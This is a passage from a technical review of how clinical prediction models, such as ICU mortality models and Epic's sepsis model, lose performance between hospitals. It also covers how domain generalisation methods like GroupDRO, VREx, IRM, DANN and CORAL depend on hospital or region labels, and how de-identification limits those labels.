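| Change from internal slope | −0.074 (−0.279 to 0.121) | −0.008 (−0.081 to 0.075) |
| Difference in false negative rates between racial groups | 0.093 (0.046 to 0.168) | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.074) |

The calibration slope compares the spread of predicted risks with the spread of actual risks on a log-odds scale. A slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means that predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The slope doesn't measure whether predictions are too high on average, since doubling every patient's predicted odds leaves it unchanged. This is a real limitation here because death rates differed so much between the study's hospitals.

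The typical loss of AUROC was small, at about 0.02. The SAPS II severity score, which supplied the 14 inputs, lost a similar amount between development and validation in its original study. But individual transfers varied widely. Models from hospital 73, which had the most stays and an unusually low death rate, lost a median of 0.087 in AUROC and 0.312 in calibration slope, while some transfers improved AUROC.

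Moving models between regions hardly worsened AUROC or calibration. Pooling several hospitals may have made the models less dependent on any one of them. However, the regional models also trained on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631, and the study does not separate the two effects.

Singh and colleagues compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. They counted a false negative when a patient died although the model had predicted a risk below the test hospital's death rate. The two groups' false negative rates typically differed by about 9 percentage points when models were transferred between hospitals and by about 4 points when they were transferred between regions, and either group could have the higher rate. Models with good AUROC and calibration did not reliably have small disparities, so subgroup errors need to be checked separately.

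Small numbers probably inflate these disparities. Hospital 338 had only 74 patients in the minority group, or four or five deaths at a death rate of 6%. Because the study reports absolute differences, chance variation pushes the typical value up. The larger regional samples would have reduced the measured disparity even if the models had been no fairer.

Their causal analysis suggests one reason why subgroup errors vary. Race was directly linked to nine inputs, including planned surgery and most of the vital signs and laboratory measurements, and four of these also varied directly with the hospital. The clinical differences between racial groups therefore changed from one hospital to another. But the overall statistical distance between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss of performance. The loss can depend on how heavily the model relies on the shifted inputs as well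 as on the size of the shift.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

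The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the discrepancy to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one in US quality reporting and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. One of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently. The fall to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a new hospital, a new definition and new timing, and we can't tell from it how much the move between hospitals contributed.

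The timing of the data matters because a model can pick up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

Another study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 for the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 for one where 4% did. Sepsis is hard to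 distinguish from other serious illness, so this pattern fits the explanation that sicker patients are harder to rank.

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees and lets a hospital refit the model to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group.

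| Version | Where tested | AUROC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's own three sites | 0.76–0.83 | Patel and colleagues |
| 1 | Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | Patel and colleagues |
| 1 | Nine hospitals, 2020–2022 | 0.54–0.72 | Patel and colleagues |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 | Wong and colleagues |
| 2 | The same four, after local refitting | 0.82–0.92 | Wong and colleagues |
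| 2 | Mass General Brigham, after local training, three definitions of sepsis | 0.85–0.94 | Dutta and colleagues |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four health systems, but every site had refitted version 2 first, so the results show how well it works after adaptation, not how well it transfers. Version 1 had fixed coefficients, but its AUROC still ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 across the independent tests in the table. The choice of patients and outcome definition can evidently matter as much as a new version of the model.

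Local refitting did not make the scores interchangeable either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. With each site's threshold set to catch 60%, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues show how much the choice of patients can affect measured performance when the model, hospitals and outcome definition are the same. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below septic patients, so including them raises the AUROC. A hospital that tested the same model only on admitted patients could therefore find an AUROC 0.14 lower.

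Measured performance also depended on the outcome definition. On the same encounters, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. Calibration was best for Sepsis-3, with an average error of 0.05 after the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Even this error is larger than the proportion of encounters that met the definition, which was 2.9%. Epic's scores are not meant to be read directly as probabilities, and these results suggest that they should not be.

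### Splitting a drop into its parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to separate the effect of a new patient mix from that of a changed relation between records and outcomes. Let $R_s(x)$ be the model's average loss on source patients with record $x$, and $R_t(x)$ its average loss on target patients with the same record. The two can only be compared for kinds of patients that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a common population $c$, which gives most weight to records that are frequent in both:

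$$P_c(x) \propto \frac{P_s(x)\,P_t(x)}{P_s(x)+P_t(x)}$$

The total increase in loss then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c[R_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]}_{\text{harder familiar patients}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c[R_t-R_s]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_c[R_t]}_{\text{unfamiliar patients}}$$

Here is an invented example with three kinds of patients, in which the loss is the percentage of wrong predictions.

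| | Planned surgery | Emergency | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of target patients | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of common population | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Error rate in source | 10% | 25% | – |
| Error rate in target | 13% | 28% | 38% |

The overall error rate rises 11 percentage points, from 13% in the source to 24% in the target. In the common population, it is 15% with the source error rates and 18% with the target ones. Harder familiar patients therefore account for 2 points of the rise (13 to 15), the changed relation for 3 (15 to 18) and unfamiliar patients for 6 (18 to 24).

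Each part of the drop suggests a different remedy. If harder familiar patients account for most of it, a modeller can retrain on the source and give those patients more weight. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, the modeller needs new outcome data from the target or additional inputs that explain the difference. If the drop comes mostly from unfamiliar patients, the modeller needs data on such patients. An oracle is still useful here, because transplant patients may be hard to predict even for a model trained on them.

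Real records contain too many kinds of patients to list, so the method trains a classifier to guess whether a record came from the source or the target. If $a(x)$ is the classifier's probability that record $x$ came from the target, and the two samples are the same size, weighting source patients by $a(x)$ and target patients by $1-a(x)$ reproduces the common population. This requires records and outcomes from both places, but fewer target outcomes than training a new model would.

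The method fails when the classifier can tell which hospital almost every record came from, because there is then almost no common population. Local differences in coding can cause this, so a modeller should harmonise the codes first. The changed-relation part also includes the effect of any unrecorded group whose share differs between hospitals, as in the fever example. The method splits an average loss, so it applies to error rates or log loss but not directly to AUROC, which depends on pairs of patients.

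Cai and colleagues tested their method on employment records and satellite images. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies (2024)* does similar work on a readmission model whose accuracy fell from 70% among general patients to 53% among patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from the different mix of patients, which the paper's method attributed mainly to two groups of diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The paper also applies the method to a model of health insurance coverage that was moved between two US states. There, the main cause was a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, and income contributed most to that change.

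Even a careful breakdown of the average performance drop can hide a group of patients whose drop is much larger. *Who experiences large model decay and why? (2025)* searches for such groups and tests whether the drop comes from a change in patient mix or in how patient features relate to the outcome. One example moves a readmission model from academic hospitals to safety-net hospitals, which treat patients regardless of their ability to pay.

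### Matching target patients to the source

A hospital may want to check whether a model still works on patients like those it was trained on, without obtaining the original records. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (May 2026), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues proposed doing this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on source patients tends to reconstruct unfamiliar records badly, so its reconstruction error measures how much a new patient differs from them. The model's developers can share the trained autoencoder instead of the patient data.

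The similarity scores have two uses. The first is to reweight target patients so that, as a group, they resemble the source. If performance then recovers, patient mix explains the loss. The second is to split target patients into similar and dissimilar groups and score the model on each. The researchers set the boundary at the 90th percentile of the source patients' scores, though other cut-offs would also be reasonable.

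They tried both on predictions of death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure, using data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. They tested a model on each hospital after training it on the other four. They scored predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, where lower is better. Scores at four hospitals were worse than in internal validation. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained larger at hospital 5.

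Matching balances only the inputs, so a gap that remains can point to a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Hospital 5 had a death rate of 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, and matching raised it only to 2.8%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same record may face a different risk there. But a lower death rate would by itself tend to improve the Brier score, so it can't fully explain the gap.

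At all five hospitals, the model had a worse (higher) Brier score on dissimilar patients. But the Brier score depends on how uncertain the outcomes are, so if dissimilar patients are sicker, even correct risk estimates would score worse on them. For example, a model that correctly predicts a 3% risk for every patient scores about 0.03, and one that correctly predicts 10% scores 0.09. The researchers also found differences in AUROC, but AUROC can change with the mix of patients too.

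How a hospital should handle patients who differ from the source patients depends on how common they are where the model will be used. If they are rare, the hospital can flag them and withhold predictions, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest for hospitals 2 and 3. At hospitals 1, 4 and 5 they were a substantial share of the patients, so the model would need adapting. The approach is least informative when so few target patients resemble the source that matching relies on a handful of people, or when the source is too small or varied for the autoencoder to learn what a typical patient looks like.

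### When little is lost

Some models perform almost as well after a shift. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and Li, 2021) followed a model that predicts hospital-acquired infections. It had an AUROC of 0.778 on records from 2019–2020 and did only slightly worse in live use the following year, despite the pandemic. Most of the loss came from differences in how the live system extracted and processed the data, not from changes in patients or care, so retraining on newer patients would not have fixed that part.

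Transferring a model between very different kinds of data is harder. In *CardioMeta*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a US population survey to identify diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The model performed clearly worse on hospital patients in MIMIC-IV. Cardiovascular disease affected 10.8% of people in the survey data and 35.1% of the hospital patients. The two datasets also defined the diseases differently, so the drop in performance again reflects changes in both the patients and the outcome.

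Epic's other models cover much of the range between these cases. Patel and colleagues found that its deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The figures were 0.70 against 0.73 for the unplanned readmission model and 0.76 against 0.89 for the end-of-life index. Although the deterioration index lost almost nothing on average, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 among surgical patients at another hospital.

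## Standard methods and where each one needs a domain label

Most domain generalisation methods add a comparison between groups of patients to ordinary training, and the domain label defines the groups. In the formulas below, $e$ is the domain label, $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ in domain $e$, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training domains, and $e_i$ is the domain of patient $i$. These methods need the label only during training. The trained model takes a patient's record as input, so a new hospital can use it without a domain label.

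### An example with three hospitals

Suppose each patient's record contains two yes-or-no features, a flag for whether a doctor ordered a certain test and a physiological marker. The flag agrees with the outcome in 90% of patients at hospital A, 70% at B and 20% at C, where doctors order the test mainly to confirm that a patient can go home. The marker agrees with the outcome in 75% of patients at all three hospitals. The model may use only one feature. It is trained on pooled data from equal numbers of patients at A and B, and C supplies no data.

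| Feature used | Error at A | Error at B | Error in the pool | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Marker | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ERM selects the flag because 0.20 is lower than 0.25. The model is then wrong for 80% of patients at hospital C. To simplify later calculations, we assume that half of the patients at each hospital have the outcome and that each feature is equally reliable for patients with and without it.

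The example is a hospital version of Colored MNIST, a test that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced using images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape agreed with the outcome in 75% of images. Its colour agreed with the outcome in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) correctly classified 87.4% of training images and 17.1% of test images.

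### GroupDRO: the worst training domain

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst training domain:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f)$$

The label determines which patients count towards each $R^e$. In the example, the flag's worst error is 0.30 and the marker's is 0.25, so GroupDRO selects the marker.

GroupDRO assumes that the target is a mixture of the training domains. The loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss in its worst component, so the marker's limit of 0.25 holds for any hospital whose patients are a mix of A's and B's. Hospital C falls outside this guarantee because the flag agrees with the outcome in 20% of its patients, and no mixture of A's 90% and B's 70% gives 20%. GroupDRO avoids the flag only because the flag's error at B is 0.30, which is higher than the marker's limit. If the flag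 agreed with the outcome in 80% of patients at B, its worst error would be 0.20, and GroupDRO would select it and fail at C. Colored MNIST has this pattern, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports a test accuracy of 22.3% for GroupDRO.

GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. It does not learn invariances, as Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, worst-case training leads to a solution that some weighted average of the domain losses would also allow. In the example, ERM would also select the marker if hospital B supplied more than three-quarters of the patients.

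### VREx: equal losses across domains

Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises differences between the domain losses. With $m$ training domains, one form of it is

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}_{e}\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

Both terms of the VREx objective use the domain label, but when the domains are the same size, only the variance depends on how the label divides the patients. The flag's errors of 0.10 and 0.30 average 0.20 and have a variance of 0.01, so its score is $0.20 + 0.01\beta$. The marker's error is 0.25 in both domains, so its score is 0.25. VREx therefore selects the marker when $\beta$ exceeds 5. The original formula sums the losses instead of averaging them, which would raise the threshold to 10.

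GroupDRO covers targets that are mixtures of the training domains with positive weights. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, which extend a trend beyond the training data and give the method its name. If we give hospital B a weight of 3.5 and hospital A a weight of −2.5, the flag's error becomes $3.5 \times 0.30 - 2.5 \times 0.10 = 0.80$, which equals its error at C. The marker's error stays at 0.25. VREx thus assumes that a target differs from the training domains in the same ways as they differ from each other, though perhaps by much more.

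*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also proves that equal losses can lead a model to the causes of the outcome. The proof requires that the record contain all of those causes, that domains differ through changes to the inputs, and that the outcome be equally predictable for every patient. Health records are unlikely to meet the first and last conditions. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theoretical case for VREx incomplete and proposed a slightly different penalty, based on the standard deviation of the losses. That standard deviation is 0.10 for the flag, so the method chooses the marker once the penalty weight exceeds 0.5.

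VREx can favor a worse model when one hospital's patients are harder to predict. Suppose no model can get below an error of 0.40 at one hospital, while a good model reaches 0.10 at another. The good model's average error is 0.25, with a variance of 0.0225. A useless model with an error of 0.40 at both hospitals has no variance, so its VREx objective is lower once $\beta$ exceeds about 6.7. Prediction is often harder at some hospitals than at others, so a large penalty is risky.

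### IRM: one best predictor for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the best predictor in each domain, rather than the size of the loss. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns a record into features, and a predictor $w$, which turns those features into a risk:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

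The domain label is needed mainly for the constraint, which requires the same $w$ to be the best available predictor in each training domain separately. For common losses, this means patients with the same features must have the same average outcome in every domain. If $\Phi$ keeps only the flag, a patient with the flag has a 90% risk at A and a 70% risk at B, so no single predictor is best at both. If $\Phi$ keeps only the marker, the risk is 75% at both hospitals and the constraint holds.

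This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce a domain's loss. A model that predicts a risk of 80% for patients with the flag and 20% for those without it is correct for the pool. Its outputs are log-odds of 1.39 and −1.39. With log loss, the gradient is −0.14 at A, where the model should be more confident, and +0.14 at B, where it should be less confident. Each squared gradient is about 0.019. For a correctly fitted marker model, both gradients are zero. The flag model still has the lower average loss, 0.50 compared with 0.56, but a large enough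 $\lambda$ makes the marker model the better choice.

IRM assumes that some set of features has the same relation to the outcome in every domain, including those without training data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) writes this assumption as $\mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid \Phi(X)=z] = \mathbb{E}^o[Y \mid \Phi(X)=z]$ for any two domains $e$ and $o$. The training domains must also be diverse enough to show which features' relations to the outcome change. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues guarantee success with more than $d - r + d/r$ suitably different domains, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of dimensions that the representation keeps. With ten inputs and five dimensions, the guarantee requires more than seven domains. They call this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. They have no equivalent guarantee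 for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

IRM helps little when hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, because a model that uses the full record already satisfies IRM's constraint. GroupDRO and VREx may still help, because they can make a simple model fit better for kinds of patients who are rare in the pooled data. IRM has the advantage when some domains are noisier than others, because its penalty does not require equal losses across domains.

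On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for VREx, compared with 73.0% for a model given no colour information. Settings for those runs, such as the penalty weight, were chosen using the test domain. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which most of the gains disappeared when settings were chosen without it.

### DANN and CORAL: matching the inputs

Domain-adversarial training and correlation alignment are designed to make the features a model extracts from patient records similar across domains. Their penalties compare the distribution of these features, $P(\Phi(x))$, between domains and don't use outcomes.

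A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) contains a second classifier, $h$, that tries to identify each patient's domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \max_{h} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big) \; - \; \lambda \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(\Phi(x_i)), e_i\big)$$

The domain label $e_i$ is the training target for $h$. Training makes $h$ better at identifying domains while changing $\Phi$ to make that task harder. A gradient reversal layer does both in a single pass by leaving the features unchanged on their way to $h$ and multiplying the gradient that returns to $\Phi$ by a negative number.

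Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues designed domain-adversarial training for domain adaptation in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Their source data had outcomes and their target data did not, so the domain label had two values, source and target, which a modeller always knows. In domain generalisation, the domain classifier must distinguish between the training domains, so every source patient needs a domain label. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) shows the extension to $N$ domains, with an $N$-class loss for the domain classifier.

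DANN is motivated by a theorem that bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, the lowest combined error that any one model could have on both domains, and terms for sample size. The distance can be estimated as $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the domain classifier's error. This estimate is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. However, Arjovsky and colleagues stress that the lowest combined error also depends on the representation $\Phi$, which can bring the distributions together and still make accurate prediction impossible.

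Correlation alignment (CORAL) has no second classifier. It directly penalises differences in the features' means, $\mu_e$, and covariances, $C_e$. A simple version is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{e < e'} \Big( \|\mu_e - \mu_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e - C_{e'}\|_F^2 \Big)$$

The second sum covers every pair of training domains, and the domain labels determine which patients contribute to each mean and covariance. CORAL assumes that matching the means and covariances is enough, while DANN can in principle detect any difference between the distributions. Both methods assume that features with the same distribution in every domain can still predict the outcome, and that their relation to the outcome is stable.

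Neither method solves the three-hospital example, even with correct domain labels. Half of the patients at A and half of those at B have the flag, so the domain classifier can do no better than chance, and the flag's mean and variance are the same at both hospitals. DANN and CORAL therefore penalize neither feature and select the flag because it gives lower error, as ERM does.

If the model kept both features, CORAL would detect a difference in their covariance, which is 0.10 at A and 0.05 at B, assuming the flag and the marker make their errors independently. But CORAL can remove this difference by dropping either feature, and dropping the marker reduces accuracy less than dropping the flag.

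A conditional version of adversarial training matches $P(\Phi(x) \mid y)$ across hospitals, which means it compares the features separately among patients with and without the outcome. This rejects the flag, which 90% of patients with the outcome have at A and 70% at B, but it can also reject good features. Suppose the risk at each age is the same at two hospitals, but one has older patients. Patients with the outcome will usually be older there too, so the method will penalise age even though its relation to risk is the same at both hospitals.

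### MLDG: rehearsing the move to a new domain

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) imitates a change of hospital during training. At each step it sets aside one or more training domains, updates the model on the others, and measures how well the updated model does on those set aside. With A for the update and B set aside, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; R^A(\theta) + \beta \, R^B\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla R^A(\theta)\big)$$

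where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\alpha$ is the size of the practice update. The label determines which patients are in each part. For a small update, the second term is approximately

$$\beta \Big( R^B(\theta) - \alpha \, \nabla R^A(\theta) \cdot \nabla R^B(\theta) \Big)$$

so MLDG favours models for which an improvement at one hospital is also an improvement at the other. It assumes that moving between training domains is good practice for moving to the target.

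The flag model from the IRM calculation fails this test, but only slightly. If its single parameter is the log-odds of 1.39, the gradients are −0.1 at A and +0.1 at B. Their product is −0.01, so the penalty is about 0.001 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. This raises the flag's total loss over the two hospitals from 1.001 to 1.002, still well below the marker's 1.125, so MLDG selects the flag at ordinary step sizes. A larger network could behave differently, because the gradients depend on how the model combines its inputs.

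### Removing the labels

Now suppose the pooled dataset has no hospital column, and the modeller splits the patients randomly into two halves. Each half has the same mixture of A and B, so the flag's error is 0.20 in both. This is lower than the marker's 0.25, and the variance between halves is zero, so ERM, GroupDRO and VREx all select the flag. The IRM penalty is also zero, because a prediction of 80% is now correct in each half.

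| Method | What the label does | Assumption about the target | Choice with hospital labels | Choice with random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | It resembles the pool | Flag | Flag |
| GroupDRO | Defines the groups for the worst loss | It is a mixture of training domains | Marker | Flag |
| VREx | Defines the groups for the variance | It continues the differences between training domains | Marker if $\beta > 5$ | Flag |
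| IRM | Defines the groups that must share a best predictor | Some features keep the same relation to the outcome | Marker if $\lambda$ is large enough | Flag |
| DANN | Gives the domain classifier its answers | Features that match across domains still predict well | Flag | Flag |
| CORAL | Defines the groups for means and covariances | The same, with these summaries enough to match | Flag | Flag |
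| MLDG | Separates practice patients from test patients | The move resembles one between training domains | Flag | Flag |

In a real sample with 500 patients in each random half, the flag's error rate would typically differ between the halves by about 2 percentage points by chance, compared with 20 points between the hospitals. This small gap contains no information about the hospitals, so a larger penalty can't recover the lost labels. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise argue that the common practice of shuffling data before training destroys the evidence of which relations are stable.

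A partly correct label preserves some of that evidence. Suppose one group is three-quarters A and one-quarter B, and the other is the reverse. The flag's errors are then 0.15 and 0.25. The flag and the marker tie under GroupDRO because both have a worst error of 0.25. VREx selects the marker only if $\beta$ exceeds 20, instead of 5.

Dividing patients into different groups is useful only if the relation worth learning is the same in every group, and some divisions are worse than random. If the modeller puts everyone with the outcome in one group and everyone else in the other, the risk for patients with the marker is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. The marker no longer has a stable relation to the outcome, so IRM would discard it along with the flag.

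### Why IRM is not a label-free method

IRM needs domain labels. Arjovsky and colleagues start from data already separated into environments, both of their formulas sum over those environments, and their sample code loops through them one at a time. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) likewise says that IRM differs from ERM in having to minimise the loss in every training environment at once. Two clinical papers mistakenly classify IRM as a method that works without domain labels. Wu and colleagues state that it "does not require domain IDs", and Hu and colleagues cite it as an example of methods that do not rely on them.

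The confusion may arise because IRM has no domain classifier and its penalty looks like an ordinary regulariser, a term that discourages complicated models. It is possible to compute the penalty on a single pooled dataset, but in the example the gradients of −0.14 and +0.14 then cancel, so the flag model's penalty is zero. Without separate environments to compare, IRM gives no protection against the flag.

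The mistake also makes published comparisons harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues specify that DANN and MLDG used regions or periods as domains, but their description of IRM names no groups. IRM belongs with the methods that need labels if it used groups; otherwise, its score does not measure what invariance across environments can achieve. Some extensions infer environments, but they need other information. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one of these, ZIN, which learns the division from auxiliary variables.

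### When invariance does harm

A feature whose relation to the outcome varies can still be the best one available. At a new hospital where the flag agrees with the outcome in 85% of patients, the flag model makes 15 errors per 100 patients and the marker model makes 25. The flag is the better choice wherever it agrees in more than 75% of patients. Across A and B, the marker model makes five more errors per 100 patients than the flag model. Accepting those extra errors is reasonable if the model may be used at hospitals like C, but unnecessary if it will only be used at A and B.

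The flag is informative even at hospital C. A model trained there would learn the reverse association, that a flagged patient is likely to do well, and its error would be only 0.20. Invariant training can't use this association because it is designed to find one rule that works everywhere. With enough local outcomes, retraining would beat the invariant model at all of these hospitals except B, where the marker remains the better single feature. Anchor regression is a compromise that limits a model's reliance on varying features without forbidding it.

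An unrecorded group can also make a useful feature look spurious. In the earlier fever example, IRM would penalise the model for using fever if the record omitted the diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis so that the model can use both inputs is better than discarding fever.

Matching input distributions can also do harm by erasing real differences in risk. If the features have exactly the same distribution at two hospitals, any model that uses only those features must predict the same average risk at both. In Wu and colleagues' source data, readmission was far more common in the West than in the South. A model with perfectly matched features would get the average risk wrong in at least one of those regions, even if the records fully explained the difference in rates.

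Arjovsky and colleagues give a more extreme case, where half of the people in the source and 90% of those in the target have the outcome. A matched classifier that predicts the outcome for half of the source must also predict it for half of the target. At best, it is right about that half and about the 10% who do not have the outcome, which gives an accuracy of 60%. (The paper gives a limit of 20%, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.) An ordinary model trained on the source could do better, since only the prevalence has changed here. A modeller should therefore compare outcome rates across the labelled domains before using DANN or CORAL, and be wary of strong matching if the rates differ for clinical reasons.

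## Using hospital, region or admission year as the domain label

Most health records contain a field that could serve as a domain label, such as a hospital number, a ward or an admission date. A modeller should first check which of these fields exist and what has been removed from them for privacy. In published tests on health records, training with such labels has mostly done no better than ERM.

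### Which fields the records contain

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) counted the categories in each field that could serve as a domain label in six intensive care databases. The databases include AUMCdb, from Amsterdam, and SICdb, from Salzburg.

| Database | Admission type | Year | Ward | Insurance | Diagnosis codes |
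|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 4 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| eICU | 4 | 2 | 331 | – | 135 |
| HiRID | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| MIMIC-III (2001–2008 part) | 4 | – | 13 | 5 | 207 |
| MIMIC-IV | 4 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 203 |
| SICdb | 3 | 9 | 4 | – | 160 |

Only admission type (surgical, medical or other) is available in all six, so a method that needs the ward or the insurer can't use all of this data. Some labels are missing from the tables but can be recovered from a hospital's history. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC switched its intensive care software from Philips CareVue to iMDsoft MetaVision in 2008. A researcher who knows this can label patients by the software in use, even without a column for it.

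When staff filled in the field also matters. They know the ward, insurer and admission type at the start of a stay, but they usually assign diagnosis codes at the end. Those codes can reflect what happened to the patient, so grouping patients by them carries some of the risk of grouping by outcome.

### What de-identification removes

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not restrict patient data that a hospital has de-identified. The simplest way to de-identify data is Safe Harbor, which requires the hospital to delete every identifier on a fixed list. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the list in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

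Several items on the list could have served as domain labels. The hospital must delete every geographic unit smaller than a state, although it may keep the first three digits of a zip code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must delete every part of a date except the year, so "January 1, 2009" becomes "2009". It must also delete device identifiers and serial numbers, which could have been used to find patients who shared a faulty monitor. Ages over 89 go into a single category, which may be why Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left out patients over 89.

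Safe Harbor does not list the hospital, ward, type of insurance or software version among the identifiers to remove. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, confirms that the names of healthcare providers may stay. But a hospital's name often reveals its city, which Safe Harbor requires removing, so an arbitrary hospital number like the one in eICU is a safer label.

There are two ways to keep more detail. A qualified expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, even if some of the listed items remain. Or a hospital can release what the law calls a limited data set, which may include full dates, towns and zip codes. The recipient must use it for research, public health or healthcare operations and sign an agreement not to identify the patients. When a domain label is missing because of de-identification, requesting a limited data set may be easier than inferring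 the label.

### Blurred years and missing regions

To de-identify MIMIC-IV, the curators moved each patient's dates into the future by a random number of days, according to PhysioNet, which distributes the database. They used one shift per patient, so the time between a patient's measurements is still correct. But two patients with an admission in "2130" may have come to the hospital in different years.

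To let researchers study changes in care, the curators also give each patient a three-year range for one reference year. In an example from MIMIC's documentation, a patient's reference year of 2153 corresponds to 2008, 2009 or 2010. If that patient returns in 2154, the second admission took place between 2009 and 2011. These ranges overlap, so repeat admissions can't be reliably sorted into separate periods. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by using one admission per patient, from within the patient's original range.

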